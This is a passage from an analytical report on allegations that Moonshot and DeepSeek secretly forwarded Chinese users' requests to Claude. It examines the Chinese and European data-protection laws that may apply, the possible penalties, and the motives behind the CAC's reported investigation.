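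The data was also a poor intelligence source in some ways. Moonshot and DeepSeek decided which requests to forward, so no American agency could choose what arrived. Anthropic saw only fragments of each user's work. Anthropic published none of the footage, code or passwords.

There is no public evidence that an agency received or used the data, but this means little because an agency would keep such use secret. Anthropic's behaviour is better evidence, and it suggests that nobody was running Moonshot's forwarding as an intelligence operation. An agency that valued a steady supply of requests from PLA users would have wanted the forwarding to continue and Anthropic to keep quiet about it. Instead, Anthropic stopped the traffic and disclosed it publicly, which gave the PLA and the companies a chance to change their passwords and habits. An agency could still have copied the data first.

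### What did Anthropic owe the people exposed?

Anthropic did not ask for the data, and Moonshot and DeepSeek had the main duty to their customers. But once Anthropic's staff realised they were looking at working passwords, they knew about a danger that the owners probably did not know about. The proxy operator could also have copied the passwords. Security researchers who find exposed passwords commonly warn the owner, and a short message would have been enough.

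In its account of the distillation campaigns, Anthropic says that it blocks requests, bans accounts and strengthens its defences. It does not mention warning any of the credentials' owners or anyone else whose data it saw, though it may have done so privately. In another case described in the report, it did contact other companies, giving Apple and Google details of fake dating apps in their stores.

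The report was a kind of warning, but it was late and vague. A password that reached Claude in May could have been at risk for four months by the time the report came out. Because Anthropic did not name the companies, a security manager could not tell whether theirs was among them. The safest response would have been to replace every password that an employee or contractor might have shown to Kimi or DeepSeek, but that is a lot of work to justify with one sentence from the report.

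Anthropic had some reasons not to warn those affected. An early warning could have alerted Moonshot before the investigation was finished. Anthropic also might not have known whom to contact, and few American companies would want to help a Russian defence agency secure its database. These reasons are weaker for the Chinese companies. Anthropic called some of them high-profile technology companies, so it could presumably have found contact details for their security teams. After it shut down the traffic, it no longer had an investigation to protect from Moonshot.

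The Chengdu case is harder because Anthropic probably could not identify the person under surveillance, and telling the PLA about the leak would have meant helping a foreign military with its surveillance. But Anthropic could at least say whether it still holds the footage, who has seen it and whether any government has a copy. It could also promise to delete the footage, although doing so would destroy some of the evidence for its accusation against Moonshot.

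## Which laws could forwarding have broken?

Chinese authorities are examining whether the transfers to Claude broke the country's data-transfer laws, ynet reported in September. If Anthropic's account is right, the companies would most clearly have broken the ordinary rules on users' inputs and personal information, which cover most requests. Whether the stricter rules on national-security data apply depends on how Chinese officials had classified the material, and that classification is not public.

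### What a chatbot company owes its users

In 2023 seven Chinese agencies issued rules for AI services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 11 requires providers to keep users' inputs confidential and not to "illegally provide" them to others (AGORA's English text, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023). The rules cover services sold through an API and count organisations as users, so they protect inputs such as an engineer's source code or a student's private question.

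Because of the word "illegally", a provider probably breaks Article 11 only if some other rule forbade the transfer. For personal information, that rule is in the National People's Congress' *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021). Before a company gives a person's information to another company, it must tell that person which company will receive it and why, and obtain "separate consent", meaning consent to that particular transfer. A user does not give this consent by accepting the general terms. If the recipient is abroad, Article 39 of the law, as quoted in Prighter's *Rules for Cross-border Provision of Personal Information*, also requires the company to explain how the person can exercise their rights against the recipient.

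The law protects any information about an identifiable person, so removing the user's name from a request is not enough if the text still identifies someone. The rules are weaker for passwords, code and business plans, which often identify nobody. The Cybersecurity Law, as amended from January 2026, requires companies to keep all user information secret. But in CSET's translation, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), the chapter on penalties does not mention the article that imposes this duty. A business whose code reached Claude might therefore do better to sue for damages.

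The companies may also have broken the rules on training. Article 7 of the generative-AI measures requires developers to use training data from lawful sources and to have consent, or another legal ground, for using any personal information in it. A developer would struggle to argue that Claude's answers came from a lawful source if it obtained them through accounts opened with stolen payment cards. The CAC could object on that ground without accepting the American view of distillation.

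### Sending personal data abroad

A company that wants to send personal information out of China generally needs to pass a security assessment by the CAC, obtain certification from a specialised body, or sign a standard contract with the recipient. Which of these it needs depends on the type and amount of data. The table gives the limits for companies that do not run critical infrastructure. They come from the CAC's March 2024 rules, as reproduced by Hao (2024) in *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows*.

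| Data sent abroad since 1 January of the current year | Requirement |
|---|---|
| ordinary personal information about fewer than 100,000 people | none of the three |
| ordinary personal information about 100,000 to 1 million people | standard contract or certification |
| sensitive personal information about fewer than 10,000 people | standard contract or certification |
| ordinary personal information about 1 million people or more, or sensitive information about 10,000 or more | security assessment |
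| important data, in any quantity | security assessment |

These limits are based on the number of people whose information is in the data, so the almost 300,000 requests Moonshot forwarded do not show which limit, if any, the company passed.

The Personal Information Protection Law treats a person's movements as sensitive information, which has no exemption for small quantities. Forwarding data about even the one person tracked in Chengdu would therefore have required a standard contract or certification.

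Moonshot and DeepSeek could hardly have met these requirements. Anthropic refuses Chinese customers, so it would not have signed a standard contract with either company. The CAC's 2022 measures on security assessments also require the exporter to examine how the foreign recipient has promised to protect the data. Neither company could have obtained such promises from a supplier that did not know it was dealing with them.

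The 2024 rules also exempt transfers that are "really necessary" to perform a contract with the person concerned, such as booking a hotel abroad. Moonshot could argue that it had promised the user an answer and needed Claude to supply it. This might be somewhat persuasive if Kimi had been overloaded, but the user had asked for Kimi, and Moonshot could have asked them to wait. The argument would not cover saving the exchange for training, or transferring data about other people named in a document, who had no contract with Moonshot.

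### How does data become "important"?

The National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) ranks data by its importance to the economy and society and by the harm that a leak could cause. The law leaves the list of important data to a catalogue that a national coordinating body prepares with government departments, and each region and department prepares a more specific one. Data that concerns matters such as national security or the "lifelines of the national economy" falls into a higher category, core data, which is subject to stricter controls.

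Companies complained for years that they could not tell which of their data counted as important, a problem the CAC's 2024 rules partly solved. A company must still identify and declare important data, but it does not have to apply for an export assessment of that data unless an authority has notified it that the data is important or has publicly classified it that way. In April 2025 the CAC said its export rules cover only important data and personal information, according to Global Times' *Cyber agency clarifies outbound data transfer regulation* (2025).

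This works reasonably well for a carmaker, which knows what its sensors record and can look up the rules for its industry. Free-trade zones have also published lists of data that needs approval before export. These cover 17 fields, including cars, medicines and civil aviation, according to Geopolitechs' *China Further Clarify Its Outbound Data flow Policy*. A chatbot company may have customers in all 17 fields and many others. It does not know what they will upload, and a file may not show that an authority has classified its contents.

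Hao's text of the rule also leaves unclear whether a company must itself be told that data is important, or whether notifying the data's original holder is enough. If an authority had told the operator of a camera network that its recordings were important, and an employee of the operator uploaded some of them to Kimi, Moonshot would argue that it could not act on a notice it had never seen.

A chatbot company can avoid sending important data abroad by processing every request inside China. If it forwards requests abroad, it has to inspect them first or accept that some may contain such data. Inspection is unreliable because software can look for ID numbers or the word "secret" but cannot easily recognise an unmarked street as the approach to a military site. Forwarding requests without users' knowledge also removes a safeguard, because users who know a file is going to an American company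 may decide not to upload it.

### State secrets and military data

State secrets fall under a separate law, the Law on Guarding State Secrets, which China last revised in 2024. It defines them as matters of national security or national interest that officials have classified through a legal procedure and that only certain people may know for a certain time. It forbids anyone to send them over the internet without the required protection. The Data Security Law leaves state secrets to this law and leaves rules on military data to the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA.

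The Chengdu material could therefore fall under military or secrecy rules rather than the CAC's export rules. That depends partly on who owned the archive, which Anthropic does not say. If the city police ran the cameras and the PLA had borrowed the recordings, civilian data rules might apply to the footage and secrecy rules to the operation. The view of a public street is unlikely to be a state secret, but the name of the person under surveillance, or the PLA's interest in them, is more likely to be one.

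### Applying the rules to Chengdu

The closest published rules concern cars. *PRC Data Security Law* (2021), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, described a draft that classed data on the flow of people and vehicles in "important and sensitive areas" as important. The final version, which took effect in October 2021, gives military zones and defence-industry units as examples of such areas. It also covers video of a car's surroundings that shows faces or number plates.

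According to Anthropic, the Chengdu cameras watched similar places. But the car rules apply to data from designing, making and using cars, not to footage from street cameras. The rules show that Chinese regulators consider this kind of information important, but not that anyone had classified these recordings. Video of a gate would also fit the rules much better than a text log.

The user, Moonshot and the proxy service each did something different with the data, so they could have broken different rules.

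| Who | Possible breach | Facts needed |
|---|---|---|
| the user | putting secret or military data into a commercial chatbot | the data was classified or military rules covered it, and the user lacked permission |
| Moonshot | giving away a user's input and personal information | the request passed through Moonshot's systems without valid consent or another legal basis |
| Moonshot | exporting important data without an assessment | an authority had notified or published this type of data as important, and Moonshot was the exporter |
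| the proxy service | unlawfully exporting, keeping or selling personal information | the service handled the data and had no legal basis for what it did with it |

Whether the user broke the law does not depend on whether the data was forwarded to Claude. Someone who uploads a state secret to an ordinary chatbot breaks the secrecy law on upload, even if the data stays in Beijing. Forwarding made the consequences worse, but the user had no reason to expect it. The user may also have done nothing wrong, since a PLA employee might have had permission to use Kimi for unclassified work.

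Article 40 of the Data Security Law bars contractors that build government systems from passing government data to others without authorisation. In the DeepSeek police example, the engineers could have broken this rule by giving DeepSeek real police records, but not by testing their tool with invented ones.

Moonshot faces a legal problem over the Chengdu surveillance data however the CAC defines its role. If Moonshot was responsible for the personal information in its own right, it needed a legal basis for passing it on. If it was processing the information for the user's organisation, Article 21 of the Personal Information Protection Law prohibited it from subcontracting the work without that organisation's consent. The tracked person's consent is a less useful test, because authorities conducting secret surveillance do not normally ask for it.

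Who exported the data could depend on where the proxy service's computers were. If they were in China, Moonshot gave the data to a domestic company, which then sent it abroad. Moonshot would still have needed a legal basis to share the data, and if it had asked the service for Claude, it could hardly claim that it didn't expect the export. If the computers were abroad, Moonshot exported the data itself. Computers in Hong Kong, Macao or Taiwan also count as abroad for this purpose, according to a CSET translator's note.

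Chinese law may apply to a proxy service abroad. The Library of Congress' *China* (2026) reports that since January 2026 the Cybersecurity Law has covered any foreign activity that endangers China's cybersecurity, whereas it previously covered only attacks and similar acts against critical infrastructure. If the consequences are grave, the authorities can freeze the operator's assets. The Data Security Law also applies to data processing abroad that harms China's national security. It counts storage as processing, so a Chinese prosecutor could in theory use it against Anthropic if the company has kept the footage.

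### What are the penalties?

| Law | Conduct | Maximum company fine | Other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Security Law, Article 46 | unlawfully exporting important data | RMB 1 million, or 10 million in serious cases | suspension of business, loss of licence |
| Data Security Law, Article 45 | breaking core-data rules and endangering national interests | RMB 10 million | suspension of business, loss of licence, possible prosecution |
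| Cybersecurity Law, Article 61 | failing to protect a network, with a large-scale leak as the result | RMB 2 million | fines for responsible staff |
| Personal Information Protection Law, Article 66 | mishandling personal information | RMB 1 million, or 50 million or 5% of the previous year's turnover in serious cases | suspension of business, loss of licence, bans on managers |

Before the amendment, an ordinary company that failed in its security duties faced a fine of at most RMB 100,000 under the Cybersecurity Law. A fine of RMB 10 million (about $1.5 million) would not seriously hurt a leading AI developer, but the penalty based on turnover could. In 2022 the CAC fined the ride-hailing company Didi just over RMB 8 billion for violating all three laws.

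The Cybersecurity Law's penalty for large leaks fits forwarding poorly because it punishes companies that fail to protect their networks, for example against intruders, whereas Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly sent the data out on purpose. The personal-information law covers deliberate sharing directly and allows larger fines, so the CAC would probably prefer it.

The generative-AI measures contain no fines. An earlier draft allowed fines of up to RMB 100,000, but the agencies removed them from the final version, according to the Library of Congress (2023). Regulators instead apply the penalties in other laws. Where those laws set no penalty, regulators can issue a warning, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. For Moonshot, which is preparing to list its shares, even a short suspension of Kimi could cost more than a fine of RMB 10 million.

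The Cybersecurity Law also requires companies to promptly tell users and the authorities when personal information has leaked or may have leaked. Anthropic published its claims on 10 September, which gave Moonshot and DeepSeek a reason to check their systems. If they then confirmed that personal information had gone to Claude and told nobody, they could have broken this rule even if the original forwarding was lawful.

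### How good are the companies' defences?

Moonshot's best argument about the Chengdu data is that it did not know what the user had uploaded. This is a strong defense against the charge of exporting important data, especially if nobody had told Moonshot or announced publicly that the data was classified as important. It would also help against a charge of supplying state secrets to foreigners, which requires intent. Under China's Law on Administrative Penalties, a company is generally not fined if it can prove it was not at fault.

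Ignorance is a much weaker defence to a charge of sharing personal information without consent. Moonshot did not need to read requests to know that it was sending customers' words to another company, and it could foresee that many requests would name people. DeepSeek's position would be worse, because it allegedly picked out users of coding harnesses, whose requests routinely contain files. According to Anthropic, both companies also saved exchanges for training, so they could have seen what they had sent.

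Disclosure could help the companies more, if they made any. A clear notice that Kimi might send requests to Claude, together with the user's separate consent, would resolve much of the complaint about that user's own information. A general term about sharing data with "service providers" would not be enough, because the law requires the company to identify the foreign recipient. Business customers can agree by contract to let a provider share their code. But a user cannot consent for everyone named in a document, and no consent replaces the security assessment required for important data.

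Moonshot's most complete defence would be that an outside reseller sold Claude under Kimi's name. If the requests never reached Moonshot, it did not forward them, and the reseller owed users a provider's duties. Moonshot would still have to explain any exchanges it bought for training, since the generative-AI measures require training data to come from lawful sources. The defence fails if Moonshot itself sent the requests to a proxy service. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, a company that hires another to process personal information must sign an agreement with it and supervise its work.

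Moonshot's records should show whether requests went from its servers to a proxy. The Cybersecurity Law requires companies to keep relevant network logs for at least six months. Logs from late July 2026 should exist until late January 2027, but Moonshot could normally have deleted its May logs in November. An order to preserve evidence would override its usual deletion schedule, but it is not publicly known whether the CAC issued one.

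### Users outside China

A foreigner who used Kimi or DeepSeek may have rights under Chinese law, because the Personal Information Protection Law covers processing in China whatever the person's nationality. But the CAC's 2024 rules waive the assessment, contract and certification for information that a company collects abroad, processes in China and sends out again, provided it adds no Chinese personal information or important data. Moonshot could therefore have forwarded a German programmer's request from Berlin through Beijing to Claude without any of the three. It would still have had to inform the programmer and obtain any consent the law requires.

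European law gives the programmer a stronger claim. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to a company without a European office if it offers services to people in the European Union. The company must have a legal ground for sharing their data, tell them who receives it, and protect it when sending it to another country. Secret forwarding through a fraudulent account would be hard to reconcile with any of these duties. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

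Such a fine may be hard to collect from a company in Beijing or Hangzhou. In January 2025 Italy's data-protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, after the company had replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. European regulators can put more pressure on app stores and local businesses. A European company whose employee pasted customer records into Kimi has its own duties under the GDPR, including reporting many data breaches within 72 hours of learning of them, but it may not know that it has anything to report.

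Anthropic writes that the laboratories' practices are "likely inconsistent with privacy laws and the labs' own terms of service", but it does not name a law or quote any terms. A user suing for breach of contract would need the terms in force on the day of the request. A promise to process data only in certain countries, or only with Kimi, would support the claim better than a general promise to respect privacy.

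How a user reached the model also matters. Many people abroad use Kimi or DeepSeek models through other companies. If such a company downloads a model and runs it on its own computers, Moonshot and DeepSeek don't receive the user's requests and so have nothing to forward. If the company instead passes requests to Moonshot's or DeepSeek's API, the user's contract is usually with that company, which may not know about the forwarding either.

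## What has China's regulator done, and why did it act?

By 22 September, twelve days after Anthropic published its report, the CAC had reportedly summoned all seven companies that Anthropic accused and was investigating two of them, Moonshot and DeepSeek. This account comes almost entirely from The Information, which relied on unnamed sources.

### What the CAC reportedly did

The CAC questioned executives from several leading AI companies before narrowing its focus, according to Dellinger. It also sent officials to Moonshot's and DeepSeek's offices, where they interviewed executives and employees to find out how serious the leak was, Sputnik reported.

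Sputnik mentions only interviews, which its Chinese text calls *yuetan*, the usual word for a formal talk to which a regulator summons a company. These talks range from requests for information to warnings with a list of things to correct. A visit to a company's offices is a more serious step, because officials can look at the systems themselves. China's personal-information law lets them copy contracts and records and inspect equipment, so they could look for payments to a proxy service as well as network logs.

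The CAC had not decided on a penalty when the story appeared, but the investigation already puts pressure on Moonshot because few investors would want to buy its shares while the regulator is considering whether to withdraw its main product.

Rahmoune (2026) reports in *IA : en Chine, DeepSeek et Moonshot visés par une enquête* that other AI companies were starting audits of their own. The five companies that the CAC had summoned but not singled out had good reason to find any problems before regulators did, because Chinese law lets regulators reduce a penalty when a company corrects a violation on its own initiative. An audit is also a sensible precaution for an innocent company, so it is not a sign of guilt.

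### How much rests on one outlet

Sputnik, Dellinger and Stan all repeated earlier reporting, so their articles are not separate confirmation. Stan wrote that The Next Web had not independently verified the story, and neither Sputnik nor Dellinger quotes a CAC official.

The unnamed sources' account of what happened deserves more trust than their account of why. The sources could be people at the companies, officials, or others who heard about the meetings. An employee whom the CAC had questioned would know what the officials asked, but could only guess why the CAC had opened the investigation. An official might know the reason, but would also have an interest in how the public saw it.

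The CAC sometimes announces such actions itself. In July 2025 it summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia over suspected back doors in one of the company's chips, and announced this the same day. It also publishes some results. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, the CAC announced an investigation of AI applications on 30 April 2026, covering data security and harmful content. It published the results of the first phase on 6 July.

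The investigation of the ride-hailing company Didi took much longer. The CAC announced it in July 2021, two days after Didi listed its shares in New York, and fined the company just over a year later. The CAC said then that Didi had also endangered national security, but withheld the details because they were sensitive. It could do the same with Moonshot, especially if the PLA really was following someone in Chengdu. The public might then learn that Moonshot had broken a rule without learning whether any military data reached Claude.

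### Is Beijing contradicting itself?

On 9 September two Chinese ministries rejected the American complaint about distillation. Within two weeks the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) was reportedly investigating two of the accused companies. The ministries and the CAC were dealing with different questions. The Commerce Ministry said that learning from another model's answers is normal, while the CAC is reportedly asking what the companies sent abroad to get those answers. A government can allow distillation and still punish a company for sending its customers' data abroad in the process.

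The two agencies' aims conflict more in practice. The Commerce Ministry objected to regional restrictions like the one that bars Chinese customers from using Claude. If Anthropic lifted its ban, more Chinese requests would go to American servers, which would add to the CAC's concerns. Chinese companies could satisfy both agencies by sending American models only harmless questions, but an engineer who needs help with a company's real code cannot easily do that.

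The alleged data transfers are also hard to separate from the training allegation, because Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded requests to collect Claude's answers for training. If the CAC announced that Moonshot had forwarded them, it would confirm much of the story behind an accusation that the Commerce Ministry had called groundless, and American officials would quote the finding at once.

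Beijing therefore has a reason to keep such a finding quiet, or to punish the companies for something vaguer, such as poor data management. A mild public outcome would be weak evidence that little had leaked.

### Would the CAC have investigated a false claim?

Regulators open investigations to find out what happened, so Dellinger read too much into an open one when he suggested that the CAC may agree with Anthropic that forwarding probably broke privacy laws. Anthropic had publicly alleged that surveillance data from a likely PLA user had reached its servers. The CAC could hardly have ignored the allegation, even if it strongly doubted it.

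A rough calculation shows how little the investigation adds. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 70% chance that Moonshot forwarded requests. Suppose also that the CAC would investigate with a probability of 95% if Moonshot had done so and 90% if it had not. After learning of the investigation, the reader should raise the estimate to

0.7 × 0.95 / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.90) ≈ 0.71

or about 71%. The exact numbers are invented, but any reasonable ones give a similar result, because the CAC had to look into the claim either way.

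The CAC went from seven companies to two because of the examples in Anthropic's report, according to The Information's Jing Yang. If so, its choice of targets gives outsiders no new evidence about whether the report is accurate. The choice would be better evidence if it had been based on something the companies told officials.

Sputnik's wording seems to go further. If officials wanted to know how serious the leak was, they had apparently accepted that there was one. However, Sputnik was paraphrasing Western reports that relied on unnamed people, and small differences in wording are usually lost in that process. Officials who were unsure whether anything had leaked might also start by asking how serious a leak could be.

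### Why these two companies?

The CAC's choice of companies is better evidence of its motives than of whether the claim is true. Anthropic's totals add up to roughly 190 million exchanges, according to Stan, and Alibaba accounts for about four-fifths of them.

| Company | Exchanges alleged | How users' data allegedly reached Claude | Example involving the Chinese state | Reported focus of the CAC |
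|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | no such allegation | none | no |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | live forwarding | surveillance data from a likely PLA user; code for a state-owned enterprise | yes |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | live forwarding | requests about a city police system | yes |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | replay | none | no |

If the regulator had mainly wanted to stop distillation or reduce the use of Claude, it would have started with Alibaba. It would have looked closely at Xiaomi if it cared about any leak of personal information, because replay sends users' words to Anthropic just as forwarding does. But Anthropic gives no example from Xiaomi that involves the Chinese state.

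The pattern therefore fits a fear of losing Chinese state and business secrets better than a general concern for privacy. Sputnik describes the same fear, and Yang's explanation also supports this interpretation.

The CAC probably had different reasons for worrying about each company. For DeepSeek, the most likely domestic concerns are the police system and a Chinese technology company's plans for its flagship AI programme. The Russian database credentials might also have been a diplomatic problem, because China would not want to explain to Russia how a Chinese company had passed them to an American one. That is a guess, and Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, did not mention the credentials in its summary.

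The choice may have more ordinary explanations. Alibaba is far larger than Moonshot and has more influence in Beijing, so the CAC may have preferred to deal with it quietly. The CAC may also have started with the two most alarming cases and left the others for later, since it had less than two weeks to work on seven companies and, Yang wrote, chose quickly. The audits that Rahmoune mentions suggest that the remaining companies did not assume the matter was over.

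### Embarrassment and an unlicensed model

The CAC would also have investigated Moonshot and DeepSeek if it had acted out of embarrassment about relying on an American model, because those two companies allegedly let Claude answer customers under their own names. Alibaba and Xiaomi allegedly used Claude behind the scenes. The allegation came a day after the foreign ministry credited China's progress in AI to self-reliance.

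Fear of a leak is a better-supported explanation for the investigation than embarrassment over reliance on Claude. The choice of companies is consistent with either motive, but officials reportedly asked how much had leaked, which is weak evidence for the first. If reliance on Claude had troubled them more, they would have asked what share of the answers Claude had written, and they would have had good reason to press Alibaba, which allegedly used Claude far more. An investigation was also an odd way to limit embarrassment, because it produced a second round of headlines once it became known. Embarrassment may still be one reason the CAC did not publicise the investigation.

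The CAC may also have had a motive closer to its everyday work, which includes licensing AI services partly to keep their answers within political limits. Claude, an American model, has no Chinese licence. If Moonshot showed people in China Claude's answers under Kimi's name, someone who asked about the 1989 Tiananmen protests might have received a frank reply.

This would give the CAC a reason to object to forwarding even if the requests contained nothing sensitive. It would also explain why Xiaomi received less attention, since Xiaomi's own model answered its users. But Moonshot could have filtered Claude's answers before showing them, and DeepSeek allegedly forwarded requests from coding harnesses, where politics rarely comes up. Sputnik's account of the government's worries is about data, not political content. Political content was probably a secondary concern, if it was one at all.

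### Earlier limits on foreign AI

The Chinese government was already uneasy about American AI before Anthropic's report. A state-owned company in Shandong province had ordered that Claude Code be replaced, and police had questioned operators of proxy services. Talks on a law against AI theft also took place in July.

The Shandong order is the most relevant of these measures, because switching a coding harness to a Chinese model is meant to keep a company's files in China. But if Anthropic is right about DeepSeek, a programmer could have given up Claude and connected a harness to DeepSeek's service, and DeepSeek could have sent the same files to Claude without the programmer knowing. This would be one of the most alarming parts of the allegation for an official who wanted state companies to stop using American tools, because a company that followed the rules would be no safer than one that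 ignored them, and its managers would have no way of telling.

The police could have had many reasons to question proxy operators, including stolen payment cards and unlicensed business, so their interest does not show that they were worried about customers' data. But it suggests the authorities knew about the trade before Anthropic described it. The operators could also be useful witnesses, because their records may show which Chinese companies bought access to Claude and when.

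A law against AI theft would presumably protect developers, not users, so the July talks have less to do with a leak. But they could cause difficulty for the Commerce Ministry. If China passes such a law, it will have to decide whether distilling a competitor's model through false accounts counts as theft. Forbidding the practice when the victim is Chinese would make it harder to defend when the victim is American.

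The CAC was also running its own campaign, an investigation of AI applications that it announced in April and that covered data security. According to Digital Policy Alert, the investigation involved Huawei, Alibaba, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Xiyu, the Chinese company behind MiniMax. Moonshot is not on that list. DeepSeek had therefore dealt with the CAC recently, though involvement in such a campaign does not mean that a company broke the rules.

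Anthropic dates DeepSeek's campaign to July, the same month the CAC published its first results. If the allegation is true, DeepSeek was sending customers' files to an American company at about the time the CAC was reporting on the safety of Chinese AI services. The CAC would then have learned about it from Anthropic's public report, which would have embarrassed the agency and given it a reason to act fast.

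These measures help explain why the CAC reacted within days, but not why it concentrated on Moonshot and DeepSeek. If the CAC had been campaigning against foreign AI, it would have had more to gain from pursuing Alibaba, or Ant Financial and ByteDance, which reportedly used Claude despite Anthropic's ban.

### Xi Jinping's visit

The Information published its story two days before Xi Jinping's visit to the United States on 24 September. Dellinger thought the timing was probably not a coincidence and suggested that the investigation might be "a bit of an olive branch" to show good faith before talks in which AI was likely to be prominent. This was Dellinger's interpretation, and the sources had not said it.

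The timing is limited evidence of Beijing's motive. Anthropic chose to publish its report on 10 September, so any prompt response would have fallen in the two weeks before the visit, whatever Beijing wanted from Washington.

The choice of companies does not fit the theory well either. The Trump administration had complained about distillation, and a gesture on that subject would have dealt with Alibaba, the largest alleged offender. Instead, the CAC was reportedly worried that an American company had obtained Chinese secrets, a concern that does not signal goodwill. A gesture also has to be visible, and while the CAC had announced its summons of Nvidia, this time the news came from unnamed people.

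Dellinger's view still has some merit. An investigation that stopped the forwarding would also end one way the companies allegedly collected Claude's answers, so Washington would benefit whatever the CAC intended. If the sources were Chinese officials, they may have meant the story partly for American readers, since talking privately to an American news outlet is one way to show restraint without admitting that the American complaint was right.

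Diplomacy may better explain why the CAC kept quiet than why it investigated. If it had announced just before the visit that military data had reached an American company, both governments would have had to respond publicly, and the subject could have dominated the meeting. The CAC could avoid this by continuing its investigation and saying nothing until Xi had returned.

### Chinese policy after September

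On 16 October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would cover the deployment of restricted Chinese models overseas but not access to them through websites, apps or APIs, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). They are meant to control Chinese technology that leaves the country. They would probably not affect a company that forwards requests to Claude, because it sends out its customers' words and files rather than its own model.

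The Chinese outlet ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026) that on 3 November China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for an AI system's whole life. Such standards could require a service to tell users which model is answering them, which would address forwarding more directly than existing data rules do. But governments usually plan legislation on this scale for much longer than two months, so the timing is not good evidence that Moonshot and DeepSeek prompted the announcement.
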